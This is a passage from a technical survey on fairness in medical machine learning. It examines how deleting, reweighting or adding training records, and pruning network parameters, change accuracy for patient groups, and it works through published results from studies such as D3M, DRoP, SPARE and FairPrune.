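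Deleting other groups' records can help a group because those records pull the model towards patterns that may not hold for it. But they also reduce random error in the group's predictions, since estimates based on more patients fluctuate less.

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate how often patients in group B develop a complication after surgery. The true rate is 30% in B and 24% in group A, and the hospital has records of 100 patients from B and 900 from A. Its estimate for B is the complication rate among the records it uses. The errors below are in percentage points, and the total error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the other two.

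| Records used | Pull towards A's rate | Random error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from B | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 100 from B, 900 from A | 5.4 | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| 100 from B, 50 from A | 2.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| 100 from B, 900 from A with a weight of 0.06 each | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

Using all the records is worse for group B than using none of group A's. Keeping 50 of A's records and deleting the other 850 is better than either. The hospital does best if it keeps all 900 and counts each as 6% of a record, because they then pull B's estimate toward A's about as much as 50 full records would, with less random error.

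If both groups share one estimate, deleting group A's records makes it less accurate for A. With all 900 of A's records, the estimate is 24.6%. With only 50 left, it is about 28%, four points too high for A. The hospital avoids this by making a separate estimate for each group.

### Records from other hospitals

The same trade-off arises when hospitals pool their data. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied it in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, using 200,859 intensive care stays at 208 American hospitals. They found that adding another hospital's records sometimes lowered the model's overall accuracy and its performance for the worst-served subgroup. They also proved that adding a sufficiently different source moves the training data further from the patients the model will serve, which raises an upper limit on the model's error, though the error itself may not rise. They advised measuring this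 distance on a small sample and adding the most similar hospitals first.

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested whether such rules help particular racial groups. For each of 12 hospitals from the same collection, they trained models on 1,000 of its records, added 1,000 records from another hospital, and measured accuracy on 400 of the first hospital's patients. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst choice of added hospital.

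| Patients | Best choice | Median choice | Worst choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| White | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 |
| Other | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 |

At one hospital, adding data from any source improved accuracy overall and for Black and White patients, but nearly every addition lowered it for patients recorded as "other". The researchers looked for a simple way to predict which additions would help a group, but found no statistically significant relationship between the change in accuracy and the group's share of the added data, the number of its records, or the similarity between its patients at the two hospitals.

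Some of this unpredictability is probably noise. At one of the 12 hospitals, 41 of 2,762 patients were Black. A test set of 400 would include about six Black patients, so one changed prediction would move the group's accuracy by about 17 percentage points. A useful rule could easily have gone undetected.

The results did track the difference between the share of a group that the model flags and the share that has the outcome. A model that flags 30% of a group when 20% have the outcome must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. In the minority groups, adding records tended to raise accuracy when it reduced this difference. But a developer can calculate the difference only after training a model with the added records, and could by then measure the group's accuracy directly.

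Tan and colleagues also corrected the predicted risks after each addition, using 200 held-out records. With the correction, even the worst addition raised accuracy for White patients by 1.2 points. For patients recorded as "other", the worst addition lowered accuracy by 13.0 points with the correction, compared with 3.4 points without it. Tan and colleagues fitted one correction for all patients, whereas Lett and colleagues corrected each group separately for emergency admissions.

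A second test used one Boston hospital and treated its elective, emergency and urgent admissions as separate sources. When the researchers added elective records to a model for urgent patients, accuracy in predicting deaths rose by 0.9 points overall but fell by 1.1 points for Hispanic patients. Adding emergency records lowered accuracy by 4.2 points for Black patients. The urgent category contained only 16 Hispanic and 17 Black patients, so the 4.2-point drop amounts to less than one patient. The 2.1-point loss for Black emergency patients when urgent records were added is more informative, because the hospital had 2,155 Black emergency patients.

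In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed that adding a second hospital's data can mislead a model. They used four public collections of chest X-rays, with between 100,000 and 243,000 images each, and nine labels such as pneumonia. They trained networks on one collection or two, then tested them on images from both hospitals, divided into four groups by hospital and by whether the patient had the disease. In 43% of 108 settings, adding the second hospital's images lowered accuracy in the worst of the four groups, even though two of the groups came from that hospital. When the number of training images was held constant, this happened in 51% of settings.

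Training on X-rays from more than one hospital can lower accuracy for the worst group because diseases are more common in some collections than in others, and a network can detect which hospital an X-ray came from. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in one collection and 1.3% in another, so a network trained on both can learn that an image from the first hospital is more likely to show pneumonia, whatever the lungs look like. Accuracy then rises for sick patients at the first hospital and healthy patients at the second, and falls for everyone else. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 settings where the worst group lost accuracy.

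They also deleted images until the disease was equally common in both collections. This often helped, but in some settings the network did worse than one trained on a single hospital's data or on both hospitals' full data. Losses were more frequent when the added hospital had fewer diseased images, which would lower the model's predicted risks and make it miss more cases at a fixed threshold. Lowering the threshold might be a simpler way to recover some of those cases. The four groups are not demographic, but the harm falls on the patients the affected hospital mainly serves.

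The effects are easier to predict when researchers vary the mix of patients within one source. *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection* varied each group's share of the training images for models that learn what ordinary scans look like and flag those that differ. A group's performance rose almost linearly with its share, with correlations of 0.98 for sex, 0.97 for age and 0.68 for race. Replacing men's images with women's therefore improves results for women at a steady rate but worsens them for men.

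In *Building a Machine Learning Model to Predict Postpartum Depression*, deleting some White patients' records did not fully remove the difference in AUC between Hispanic (0.713) and White (0.726) patients. This is weak evidence against deletion, because the original difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.17).

### Deleting the records that hurt the worst group

These studies added or removed records in bulk. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, estimate the effect of each record and delete only the harmful ones. Their method has four steps:

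1. For every training record, estimate how much its presence raises or lowers the model's confidence in the right answer on each record of a separate validation set.
2. Average these effects over the validation records in each group, which gives the training record's effect on that group.
3. Combine the group effects into one score, weighting each group by exp(its loss), as group DRO does.
4. Delete every training record with a negative score and train a new model on the rest.

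Measuring the effects in step 1 exactly would mean retraining the model once for each record. D3M instead assumes that the model's confidence on a validation record is roughly the sum of separate contributions from the training records. It estimates these contributions from gradients, which describe how a small change in each parameter would alter the model's output. If two records push the parameters in the same direction, training on one helps the model with the other. The researchers average the estimates over 100 networks, each trained on half of the data, to reduce noise.

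Suppose group A has a loss of 0.3 and group B a loss of 0.9, which gives weights of 0.35 and 0.65 in step 3. A record that helps A by 0.02 and hurts B by 0.03 scores −0.012, and the developer deletes it. A record that helps A by 0.05 and hurts B by 0.02 scores +0.005 and stays in the training set. D3M therefore keeps a record that hurts the worst-off group if it helps another group enough.

Jain and colleagues tested the method on four non-medical benchmarks. Two use photographs of celebrities, one involves classifying pictures of birds as land birds or water birds, and one involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. In each dataset, a misleading cue usually goes with the right answer. For example, 94% of the people labelled blond are women, so a model can learn to guess hair colour from sex. The table shows percentage accuracy in the worst group.

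| | Age of celebrities | Blond hair | Birds | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| Deleting records until the groups are equal in size | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
| Group DRO | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |
| D3M | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| D3M without any group labels | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |

On the age task, equalising the groups would mean deleting 30,000 of 50,000 images, whereas D3M deleted about 10,000. D3M needs group labels only for the validation set, which would suit a hospital that records race for some of its patients. The version in the last row estimates the groups by finding validation records that depend on an unusual set of training records.

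Many of the deleted photographs had wrong labels, such as grey hair marked as blond. Others showed unusual combinations, such as young people with grey hair. Unusual combinations in hospital records deserve more caution, because a record of a young patient with a disease of old age may accurately describe a rare case. Deleting such records could make the model worse for similar patients.

The gains on these benchmarks are also unlikely to carry over in full. The datasets contain a strong misleading cue, and removing the records that teach it lets the model learn better patterns. The hospital shortcut in chest X-rays is a similar cue. The Stanford records probably contain weaker ones, since group DRO barely improved on pooled training there but raised the worst group's accuracy by 10 to 45 points on these benchmarks. The comparison also covers only the worst group, so it can support claims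 under the worst-off standard but not the every-group standard.

### Setting a quota for each class

Most developers who prune data want to reduce the computation needed for training. They typically score each record by how difficult or uncertain a preliminary model finds it, delete the least useful records, and judge the result by average accuracy. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) examined how this affects individual classes, the categories a classifier can assign. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, one method with excellent average accuracy deleted some classes entirely when it kept a tenth of the images.

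Their alternative, DRoP, sets a quota for each class:

share of the class kept = overall share kept × the class's error rate / average error rate.

If a model misclassifies 10% of one class and 40% of another, each with 1,000 images, a developer who wants to keep half of the images divides them in proportion to the error rates, keeping 200 from the easier class and 800 from the harder one. The developer chooses randomly within each class, because keeping only difficult images would misrepresent the class.

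The researchers used a simple model to explain why the quotas help. Two classes have bell-shaped distributions along a single measurement, one twice as wide as the other, and a classifier chooses a cutoff between them. With equal numbers of records, the cutoff with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide one. Deleting records is an indirect way of moving this cutoff. If the developer keeps half as many records from the narrow class as from the wide one, the best cutoff moves and both error rates become 9.1%, which is 4.3 points worse for the narrow class and 3.0 points better for the wide one.

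On CIFAR-100, deleting half of the images according to these quotas raised accuracy in the worst class from 35.8% to 45.4% but lowered average accuracy by a little under six points. Keeping all the images and weighting each class by its error rate raised worst-class accuracy by only 5.7 points. One possible reason is that weights often have little effect on a large network, while deletion removes the records from training entirely.

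A later paper, *RCAP* (Hassan, Khare and Paik, 2026), reports a less favourable comparison. It tests its own method, also called RCAP, against seven existing ones, including DRoP under its earlier name, MetriQ. RCAP chooses a new subset of the data in every pass through the training set. It takes records from each class in proportion to the square root of the class's size times its total loss, and is more likely to choose records with a high loss. A cap on each record's loss keeps mislabelled records from appearing every time. The table shows percentage accuracy in the worst class. ImageNet has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and iNaturalist has over 600,000 pictures of living things in 13 classes of very unequal size.

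| Dataset and share deleted | All records | DRoP | Random subset, new in each pass | RCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 55.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 55.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 90% | 55.0 | 11.0 | 35.3 | 48.3 |
| ImageNet, 50% | 20.7 | 0.0 | 19.3 | 24.0 |
| iNaturalist, 90% | 69.7 | 65.1 | 0.7 | 68.5 |

After half of ImageNet's training images were deleted, the models trained using DRoP and three of the other methods got every image in the worst class wrong, although their average accuracy was between 72% and 80%. On iNaturalist, models trained on random subsets had an average accuracy of 70% but recognised almost nothing in the worst class. A developer who checked only the average could miss a model's failure on an entire class.

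DRoP's ten-point gain on CIFAR-100 also disappeared in this comparison. Hassan and colleagues' network already reached 55.0% accuracy in the worst class when trained on all the data, compared with 35.8% for the network in the original test. With DRoP, worst-class accuracy was 54.0%, and average accuracy fell from 77.9% to 69.5%. The gain depended on a weak starting point, as it did for the fairness methods in the 2026 benchmark of image classifiers.

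None of these datasets is medical, and their classes correspond to diagnoses or outcomes rather than patient groups. Patients with dark skin may have any of 114 skin conditions, so a quota for each condition does not protect them as a group. Vysogorets and colleagues did apply their quotas to groups in the bird pictures. Worst-group accuracy improved significantly, but average accuracy dropped sharply once they had deleted more than about 60% of the images.

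Deleting records by outcome would also distort predicted risks. If a hospital deletes half the survivors before training a model of deaths, it doubles the odds of death in the training data. Patients with a true risk of 10% then get a prediction of about 18%. The hospital can correct the predictions because it knows how many survivors it deleted, but it has to remember to do so.

### A separate set of weights for each group

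Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking fairness in medical imaging*, aim for the best achievable accuracy in each group. They use extra computing power to build a separate model for each group, and reject closing the gaps between groups within one shared model.

One experiment used Fitzpatrick-17k, whose skin photographs are rated from type 1 (lightest) to type 6 (darkest). Types 1 to 3 counted as light and 4 to 6 as dark, and models were trained on different combinations of types. Accuracy on light skin peaked when the training set contained types 1 to 4. It was 2.1% higher than with all the images, a statistically significant difference. Adding type 4 to the light-skin images improved accuracy on light skin, but also adding types 5 and 6 reduced it. For dark skin, training on light-skin images alone worked better than training on dark-skin images alone, because there were many more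 of them. Removing the darkest images would therefore suit a model for light skin, but a hospital would not want to use that model for everyone.

Their method, SPARE, replaces deletion with a weight between 0 and 1. To build the model for light skin, for example, the developer first trains a preliminary diagnostic classifier and a second classifier that predicts a patient's group from the image. Every image in the dataset then gets two distances:

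- the distance to the diagnostic boundary, which is the smallest change to the pixels that makes the first classifier change its diagnosis;
- the distance to the group, which is the smallest change that makes the second classifier label the image as light skin, or zero if it already does.

An image close to the diagnostic boundary is ambiguous, so the model should learn more from it. An image close to the group resembles the patients whom the model will serve. SPARE averages the two distances, with equal weight by default, and sets the image's weight to exp(−average distance). These invented examples show the result:

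| Image | Distance to diagnostic boundary | Distance to group | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin, ambiguous | 0.1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Light skin, clear-cut | 0.4 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Medium-dark skin, ambiguous | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.82 |
| Very dark skin, clear-cut | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.37 |

The developer trains the light-skin model on all images with these weights, then repeats the procedure for dark skin. In experiments, most images from the model's own group had weights above 0.8, and images of more distant skin types had lower weights.

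Xu and colleagues justify the design with an upper limit on the model's error in its own group. One term of the limit shrinks as the amount of data grows. Another adds up, over all images, the model's loss on the image times the mismatch between the image's share of the weighted data and its share of the group's data. The limit supports giving less weight to images unlike the group's, but not giving more weight to ambiguous images from other groups, since these tend to have a high loss and would increase the sum. The support for that part of the method comes from experiments.

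The experiments used a standard network, ResNet-18, and the datasets Fitzpatrick-17k and ISIC 2019, where the groups were younger and older patients. The table shows F1 scores.

| | Light skin | Dark skin | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.449 | 0.490 | 0.743 | 0.758 |
| One model per group, own images only | 0.453 | 0.492 | 0.749 | 0.762 |
| One model per group, least useful images deleted | 0.476 | 0.512 | 0.764 | 0.775 |
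| SPARE | 0.488 | 0.517 | 0.780 | 0.796 |

SPARE raised F1 for every patient group on both datasets. The light-skin group, which had more images but the lower score, gained more than the dark-skin group. Older and younger patients both gained almost 0.04, so the difference between them hardly changed (0.015 before, 0.016 after). Results were similar with a second network design, where the four groups gained 0.016 to 0.047. SPARE also scored higher than methods that prune or simplify the network itself.

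Models trained only on their own group's images hardly improved on the pooled model, in line with the hospital results of Pfohl and colleagues. Most of the benefit came from choosing which of the other group's images to use. The variant in the third row used the same distances as SPARE but deleted images beyond a cutoff, and achieved between 45% and 81% of SPARE's gain, depending on the group. Weights based only on similarity to the group did about as well as deletion, with scores of 0.473 for light skin and 0.508 for dark skin. Weights based only on ambiguity did worse, at 0.466 and 0.495.

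### How far the skin results reach

The F1 scores are averages over three training runs, with no range given for the gains. A fifth of each dataset was used for testing. For Fitzpatrick-17k this is about 3,300 images, or 29 per condition across both skin groups, so a few images can noticeably change the score for a condition. The gains are unlikely to all be due to chance, because they are consistent across four groups and two network designs, but their size is uncertain.

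The pooled model may also have been weaker than necessary. The researchers tried three learning rates for it and shrank every image to 128 by 128 pixels. SPARE also trains two full networks, while pooled training has one. A fairer comparison might average the predictions of two networks trained on the pooled data, which often improves accuracy, but the baselines did not include this. The doubled size probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because sharing half of the layers between the groups' models kept most of it, with F1 scores of 0.479 for light skin, 0.771 for younger patients and 0.785 for older ones.

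F1, precision and recall do not measure calibration. A hospital that acts when a predicted risk passes a threshold needs accurate probabilities, but SPARE trains on a distorted mix in which ambiguous images count for more than clear ones. The method does not correct its predictions for this, and the study does not report whether they match observed frequencies. The evidence also comes only from skin images. In hospital records, a small change to a laboratory value may not measure similarity between patients the way a small change to pixels does between photographs.

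Each dataset had only two groups, but a hospital that wanted a model for every combination of sex, race and age band would need dozens of models, many trained on few patients. Xu and colleagues suggest merging similar groups, or giving each group a small add-on to a shared model. Either would bring back some of the compromise between groups that separate models are meant to avoid.

Regardless of the details of SPARE, a hospital with separate models can keep using the pooled model for any group whose own model performs worse on validation data. Xu and colleagues make the same point about groups that a model already serves well. With enough validation data from each group, this fallback comes close to guaranteeing that the every-group standard is met.

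The hospital must, however, know which model to use for each patient. Age is usually on file, but skin type often is not, and SPARE then relies on its group predictor. The published scores come from applying each group's model to that group's patients, so they do not reflect any loss in performance when a patient is assigned to the wrong model. Wrong assignments are most likely for skin types 3 and 4, which are on either side of the dividing line, but they may do little harm there because such images resemble both groups.

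Using a patient's group can also build past inequality into the predictions. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* compared two models that predicted which emergency patients would be admitted, one with race as an input and one without. Overall accuracy was the same, and AUC was nearly the same (0.839 against 0.838). But with race included, the share of admitted patients that the model identified fell from 54% to 43% for Black patients and from 49% to 39% for Hispanic patients, while it rose from 64.7% to 65.4% for White patients. Black patients also had fewer false alarms, which suggests that adding race mainly lowered their scores.

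In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, by contrast, including race as a predictor improved calibration and false negative rates for minority patients. Training separate models for each race did not help further, probably because the groups were small. The results may differ because cancer recurrence is a fact about the patient's health, whereas past admission decisions may be biased, and a model trained only on Black patients would learn that bias.

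## Deleting parts of a trained network

SPARE needs a new model for every patient group. A developer who already has one trained network can instead delete some of its parameters by setting them to zero. Engineers usually do this to make a network small and fast enough for a phone or a camera. They delete the parameters with the smallest absolute values, then train the remaining ones a little longer (fine-tuning). *Balancing Act* (Hashemizadeh, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) cites tests in which ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, kept essentially all of its accuracy after losing up to 85% of its parameters.

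### Why pruning for size can hurt one group more

Average accuracy can hold steady after pruning while accuracy falls for some groups. Paganini (2020), in *Prune Responsibly*, examined more than 100,000 pruned image classifiers and found that pruning created or worsened differences in performance between the categories they recognise.

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer an explanation. They measure the harm to a group by its excessive loss, which is the group's average loss after pruning minus its average loss before. They prove an upper limit on it:

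excessive loss ≤ gradient × distance + ½ × curvature × distance² + a small remainder

The distance is how far pruning moves the parameters, and it is the same for every group. The gradient measures how steeply the group's loss changes as the parameters move, and the curvature measures how fast that slope changes. If the distance is 0.5, the limit is 0.01 + 0.125 = 0.135 for a group with a gradient of 0.02 and a curvature of 1, and 0.04 + 0.375 = 0.415 for a group with a gradient of 0.08 and a curvature of 3.

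Small groups tend to have larger gradients at the end of pooled training. Training stops where the average loss no longer falls, and there the groups' gradients, weighted by each group's share of the records, add up to zero. If group A makes up 80% of the records and group B 20%, B's gradient must be four times as long as A's and point the opposite way. With three or more groups, a smaller group doesn't always have a larger gradient, because the gradients of two large groups can offset each other.

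The curvature depends partly on how uncertain the predictions are. It grows with p × (1 − p), where p is the predicted risk. This product is 0.25 at a risk of 50% and about 0.05 at a risk of 5%, so a group with many patients near 50% is more vulnerable to pruning.

These are limits, so a group with a higher limit need not lose more, but experiments on face photographs fit the pattern. Tran and colleagues trained a network to classify faces by ethnicity and pruned it to various degrees. Accuracy barely changed or even rose for white people, who made up 42% of the photographs. For the smallest group, recorded as "others" and making up 7%, accuracy started much lower and dropped sharply. *Integrating Fairness and Model Pruning Through Bi-level Optimization* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that on two other collections of face photographs, the accuracy gap between men and women generally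 widened as conventional pruning deleted more parameters.

Skin images did not show the same effect. Meyer and Wong (2022), in *A Fair Loss Function for Network Pruning*, trained networks on images of light skin from Fitzpatrick-17k to tell malignant, benign and non-cancerous conditions apart. One unpruned network had an AUC of 0.82 on medium skin and 0.73 on dark skin. The gap did not widen as they pruned more heavily, and the AUC changed more for medium skin than for dark skin. One possible reason is that the training set had no images of either group, so neither had influenced the network more than the other.

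Meyer and Wong also tested a remedy that gives more weight during pruning to images the original network classified with little confidence. It helped substantially on face photographs, where pruning had created most of the gap, but very little on skin images. They concluded that the remedy may reduce only the bias that pruning introduces, and cannot correct bias that was there before.

Tran and colleagues propose fine-tuning the pruned network so that every group's loss equals the overall loss. In one test with 90% of the parameters deleted, this cut the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served age groups from 13.4 to 5 percentage points, but overall accuracy fell from 55.9% to 47.2%. Because overall accuracy lies between the accuracies of the best-served and worst-served groups, accuracy for the best-served group was at least 55.9% before and at most 52.2% after (47.2 plus the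 5-point gap), a loss of at least 3.7 points. The published figures are not enough to tell whether accuracy improved for the worst-served group.

### FairPrune, step by step

Wu and colleagues turned pruning to a different purpose. Their method, FairPrune, starts from an ordinary network trained on all patients and chooses deletions that narrow the gap between a worse-served and a better-served group. It works in rounds:

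1. Take small batches of training images from each group.
2. For every parameter, estimate how much each group's loss would rise without it. This estimate, called the parameter's saliency for the group, is ½ × curvature × value².
3. Compute a combined score: the saliency for the worse-served group minus β times the saliency for the better-served group. Average the scores over many batches.
4. Delete the parameters with the lowest scores.
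5. Repeat until the gap is small enough.

Wu and colleagues deleted 5% of the parameters per round on Fitzpatrick-17k and 10% on ISIC 2019. They used validation images to choose β and the total share of parameters to delete, settling on 0.33 and 35% for Fitzpatrick-17k and 0.2 and 50% for ISIC 2019. They did not fine-tune the network afterwards.

The table applies the formula to three invented parameters, each with a value of 0.5, when β is 0.33. Half the squared value is 0.125, so each parameter's saliency is 0.125 times its curvature.

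| | Curvature, worse-served group | Curvature, better-served group | Predicted rise in loss, worse-served | Predicted rise in loss, better-served | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter 1 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.025 | 0.375 | −0.10 |
| Parameter 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.025 | +0.02 |
| Parameter 3 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.025 | +0.37 |

FairPrune deletes parameter 1 first. This raises predicted loss by 0.025 for the worse-served group and by 0.375 for the better-served group, so the gap between them shrinks by 0.35. Optimal brain damage, a 1990 technique that prunes by saliency, would delete parameter 2 first because that does the least harm overall. Deleting either parameter harms the worse-served group equally. FairPrune deletes parameter 1 first only because this does fifteen times as much damage to the better-served group as deleting parameter 2 would.

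This preference is part of the method's stated objective, which is to minimise the rise in the worse-served group's error and maximise the rise in the better-served group's. The multiplier β sets the weight of the second aim. If β were zero, the method would only minimise the rise in the worse-served group's error.

As long as the curvatures are positive, the formula also predicts that no deletion can help anyone. If the worse-served group does gain, the gain must come from something the formula leaves out, and the main omission is the gradient. The fuller estimate of the change in a group's loss is

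−gradient × value + ½ × curvature × value².

Wu and colleagues drop the first term because a fully trained network is at a minimum of its loss, where the gradient is close to zero. This is true of the average loss over all patients, but the gradients for individual groups can still be sizeable if they cancel out. If the worse-served group's gradient for parameter 1 is 0.1, deleting the parameter lowers that group's loss, changing it by −0.05 + 0.025 = −0.025. If the gradient is −0.1, the group's loss rises by 0.075, three times the predicted amount, but FairPrune gives the parameter the same score in both cases.

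The method also assumes that the effect of deleting many parameters is the sum of their separate effects. Wu and colleagues used VGG-11, which has about 129 million parameters in the version tested in *Enhancing Fairness in Skin Lesion Classification for Medical Diagnosis Using Prune Learning*. At that size, a round that prunes 5% of the parameters deletes more than six million at once.

### What FairPrune did to each group

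Wu and colleagues compared FairPrune with the unpruned network and with ordinary saliency pruning that deleted the same share of parameters. The worse-served groups were patients with light skin on Fitzpatrick-17k and men on ISIC 2019. The table shows F1 scores.

| | Light skin | Dark skin | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned network | 0.473 | 0.546 | 0.716 | 0.744 |
| Ordinary pruning | 0.475 | 0.536 | 0.711 | 0.749 |
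| FairPrune | 0.459 | 0.507 | 0.710 | 0.707 |

FairPrune narrowed the gap by skin tone from 0.073 to 0.048 and the gap by sex from 0.028 to 0.003, but every group's score fell. The better-served groups lost the most, 0.039 for dark skin and 0.037 for women, while the worse-served groups lost 0.014 for light skin and 0.006 for men. This is levelling down, and taken at face value it fails all three standards for "no cost" on both datasets. The loss for men could be due to chance, because it is small and the study gives no range for its scores.

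FairPrune looks worse when compared with ordinary pruning. On ISIC 2019, men scored almost the same with both methods, but women scored 0.042 lower with FairPrune. On Fitzpatrick-17k, FairPrune left patients with light skin worse off than before pruning, while ordinary pruning did not.

Wu and colleagues claim that FairPrune loses less accuracy than other fairness methods at a similar level of fairness. They compared it with two methods that train the network to hide the patient's group and one that trains a separate classifier for each group. All three lowered the F1 score for every group on both datasets, and FairPrune had a higher average score than the two that hide the group.

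A common summary score makes such results look better than they are. *Achieving Fairness Through Channel Pruning for Dermatological Disease Diagnosis* uses FATE, the percentage change in F1 minus the percentage change in a gap between groups. On Fitzpatrick-17k, FairPrune reduced average F1 by 5.3% and the gap between groups in the share of true cases found by 8.6%, so its FATE score was +0.033. Both groups had lower F1 scores than before, even though a positive FATE score is supposed to indicate a better balance of accuracy and fairness.

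### Deleting what reveals skin tone

Other pruning methods look for and delete the parts of a network that respond to the patient's group, without trying to raise anyone's error. Ghadiri, Pagnucco and Song do this in *XTranPrune* for a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and calculates how much each patch should draw on every other. They train two copies, one to diagnose skin conditions and one to predict skin tone. They then use an explanation technique to estimate how much each connection between patches contributes to each copy's output.

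XTranPrune protects the 80% of connections that matter most to the diagnosis. Of the remaining 20%, it deletes the two fifths that matter most for predicting skin tone, or about 8% of all connections per round. It stops when a fairness measure on validation images no longer improves.

Ghadiri and colleagues tested this on Fitzpatrick-17k, with its conditions merged into three classes, and on PAD-UFES-20, a set of 2,298 skin images with six diagnoses. They report F1 for all patients and for the worst-served of six skin types. They also re-ran FairPrune and compared it and the other rival methods with an unpruned ResNet-18.

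| F1 score, % | Fitzpatrick-17k, all | Fitzpatrick-17k, worst skin type | PAD-UFES-20, all | PAD-UFES-20, worst skin type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unpruned | 74.3 | 68.5 | 63.7 | 26.0 |
| FairPrune, re-run | 61.6 | 57.9 | 45.5 | 18.4 |
| Transformer, unpruned | 76.1 | 58.6 | 62.9 | 55.8 |
| Transformer after XTranPrune | 73.5 | 69.1 | 62.0 | 57.0 |

On Fitzpatrick-17k, XTranPrune raised the score by 10.5 points for the skin type that the transformer had served worst. The overall score fell by 2.5 points, so scores for some other skin types probably fell. Compared with the unpruned transformer, the pruned one meets the worst-off standard but not the average standard.

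The unpruned ResNet-18 scored 68.5% for its worst skin type, within a point of the pruned transformer, and did slightly better overall. A hospital could therefore have protected its worst-served patients nearly as well by choosing ResNet-18 instead of pruning the transformer. If a network fails one group badly, the developer's first step may be to try another design.

On PAD-UFES-20, the worst-group gain was 1.2 points, and the ResNet-18 did far worse than the transformer. These scores are very uncertain because a fifth of the images, about 460, were spread across six diagnoses and six skin types.

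XTranPrune's results also depend heavily on how it measures each connection's contribution. With the transformer's own attention values in place of the explanation technique, the lowest score for any skin type on Fitzpatrick-17k was 54.1%, lower than before pruning.

SCP-FairPrune, the method in *Achieving Fairness Through Channel Pruning for Dermatological Disease Diagnosis*, works on convolutional networks, whose layers are made up of channels that each respond to one kind of visual pattern. It measures how well each channel in the last convolutional layer separates the two patient groups. It then deletes the 2% that separate them most sharply, fine-tunes the network, and repeats this up to three times.

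Its developers applied it to a network that FairPrune had already pruned. Compared with the unpruned network, F1 on Fitzpatrick-17k rose from 0.473 to 0.492 for light skin and from 0.546 to 0.547 for dark skin. Since FairPrune alone had lowered both scores, much of the recovery probably comes from the fine-tuning that FairPrune omits. On ISIC 2019, with a ResNet-18, the score rose from 0.723 to 0.735 for men but fell from 0.746 to 0.736 for women.

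Xu and colleagues re-ran SCP-FairPrune in 2026, using the settings from the original study, two network designs, and age groups instead of sex on ISIC 2019. These are their F1 scores, averaged over three runs:

| | Light skin | Dark skin | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unpruned | 0.449 | 0.490 | 0.743 | 0.758 |
| ResNet-18, SCP-FairPrune | 0.469 | 0.490 | 0.746 | 0.760 |
| VGG-11, unpruned | 0.422 | 0.476 | 0.687 | 0.766 |
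| VGG-11, SCP-FairPrune | 0.438 | 0.478 | 0.683 | 0.761 |

With ResNet-18, no group's score fell, and the score for dark skin stayed the same. With VGG-11, scores rose for both skin-tone groups but fell slightly for both age groups. Only the gains for light skin, 0.020 and 0.016, stand out. The other changes were 0.005 or less and could easily be noise. Light skin was the worse-served group, so SCP-FairPrune meets the worst-off standard on Fitzpatrick-17k, and apparently the every-group standard too. In the same tests, FairQuantize, a related method that stores some parameters less precisely instead of deleting them, lowered F1 in all eight comparisons.

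These gains are modest next to the effect of ordinary training choices. The unpruned VGG-11 scored 0.422 on light skin in the tests by Xu and colleagues and 0.473 in those by Wu and colleagues, a difference about three times the 0.016 that pruning added.

*Enhancing Fairness in Skin Lesion Classification for Medical Diagnosis Using Prune Learning* prunes a network without using group labels. A skin lesion usually fills a small part of the image. A channel that responds to the lesion therefore has a few high values and many low ones, while a channel that responds to the surrounding skin has moderate values nearly everywhere. The method uses the skewness of each channel's values to distinguish these two patterns, and removes the skin-focused channels before fine-tuning.

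Pruning removed 229 channels from VGG-11 on ISIC 2019. The gap between light and dark skin in the share of cases found shrank from 6.7 to 5.1 percentage points, while overall F1 fell from 0.66 to 0.65. With a vision transformer, pruning only attention heads, the components that relate image patches to one another, reduced the gap from 7.4 to 6.5 points and raised F1 from 0.73 to 0.75. Another variant widened the gap to 10 points. The study does not report F1 for each group, so it is unclear whether diagnoses improved for either one.

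Its comparison with SCP-FairPrune suggests that these changes in the gap are within the noise. The researchers deleted 229 channels with SCP-FairPrune in two ways, by setting their outputs to zero and by removing them. Both should produce the same network before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning the gaps were 5.3 and 9.4 points. The origin of the skin-tone labels is also uncertain. The study attributes them to ISIC 2019, but Wu and colleagues grouped that dataset by sex because it does not provide skin tones.

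### Whether the gains hold for new patients

A pruned network can be fair on its training data but not on new data. Hashemizadeh and colleagues tested this by measuring how much more accuracy the worst-hit group loses than the network as a whole. If pruning lowers accuracy by 2 points overall and by 5 points in one group, that group's extra loss is 3 points. Their method fine-tunes the pruned network and raises a group's weight whenever its extra loss exceeds a set tolerance.

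The table compares it with fine-tuning alone on two sets of face photographs and on CIFAR-100, where the groups are the 100 classes. Each figure is the worst-hit group's extra loss in percentage points.

| Test | Fine-tuning alone, training images | Fairness method, training images | Fine-tuning alone, new images | Fairness method, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces by race, 99% deleted | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
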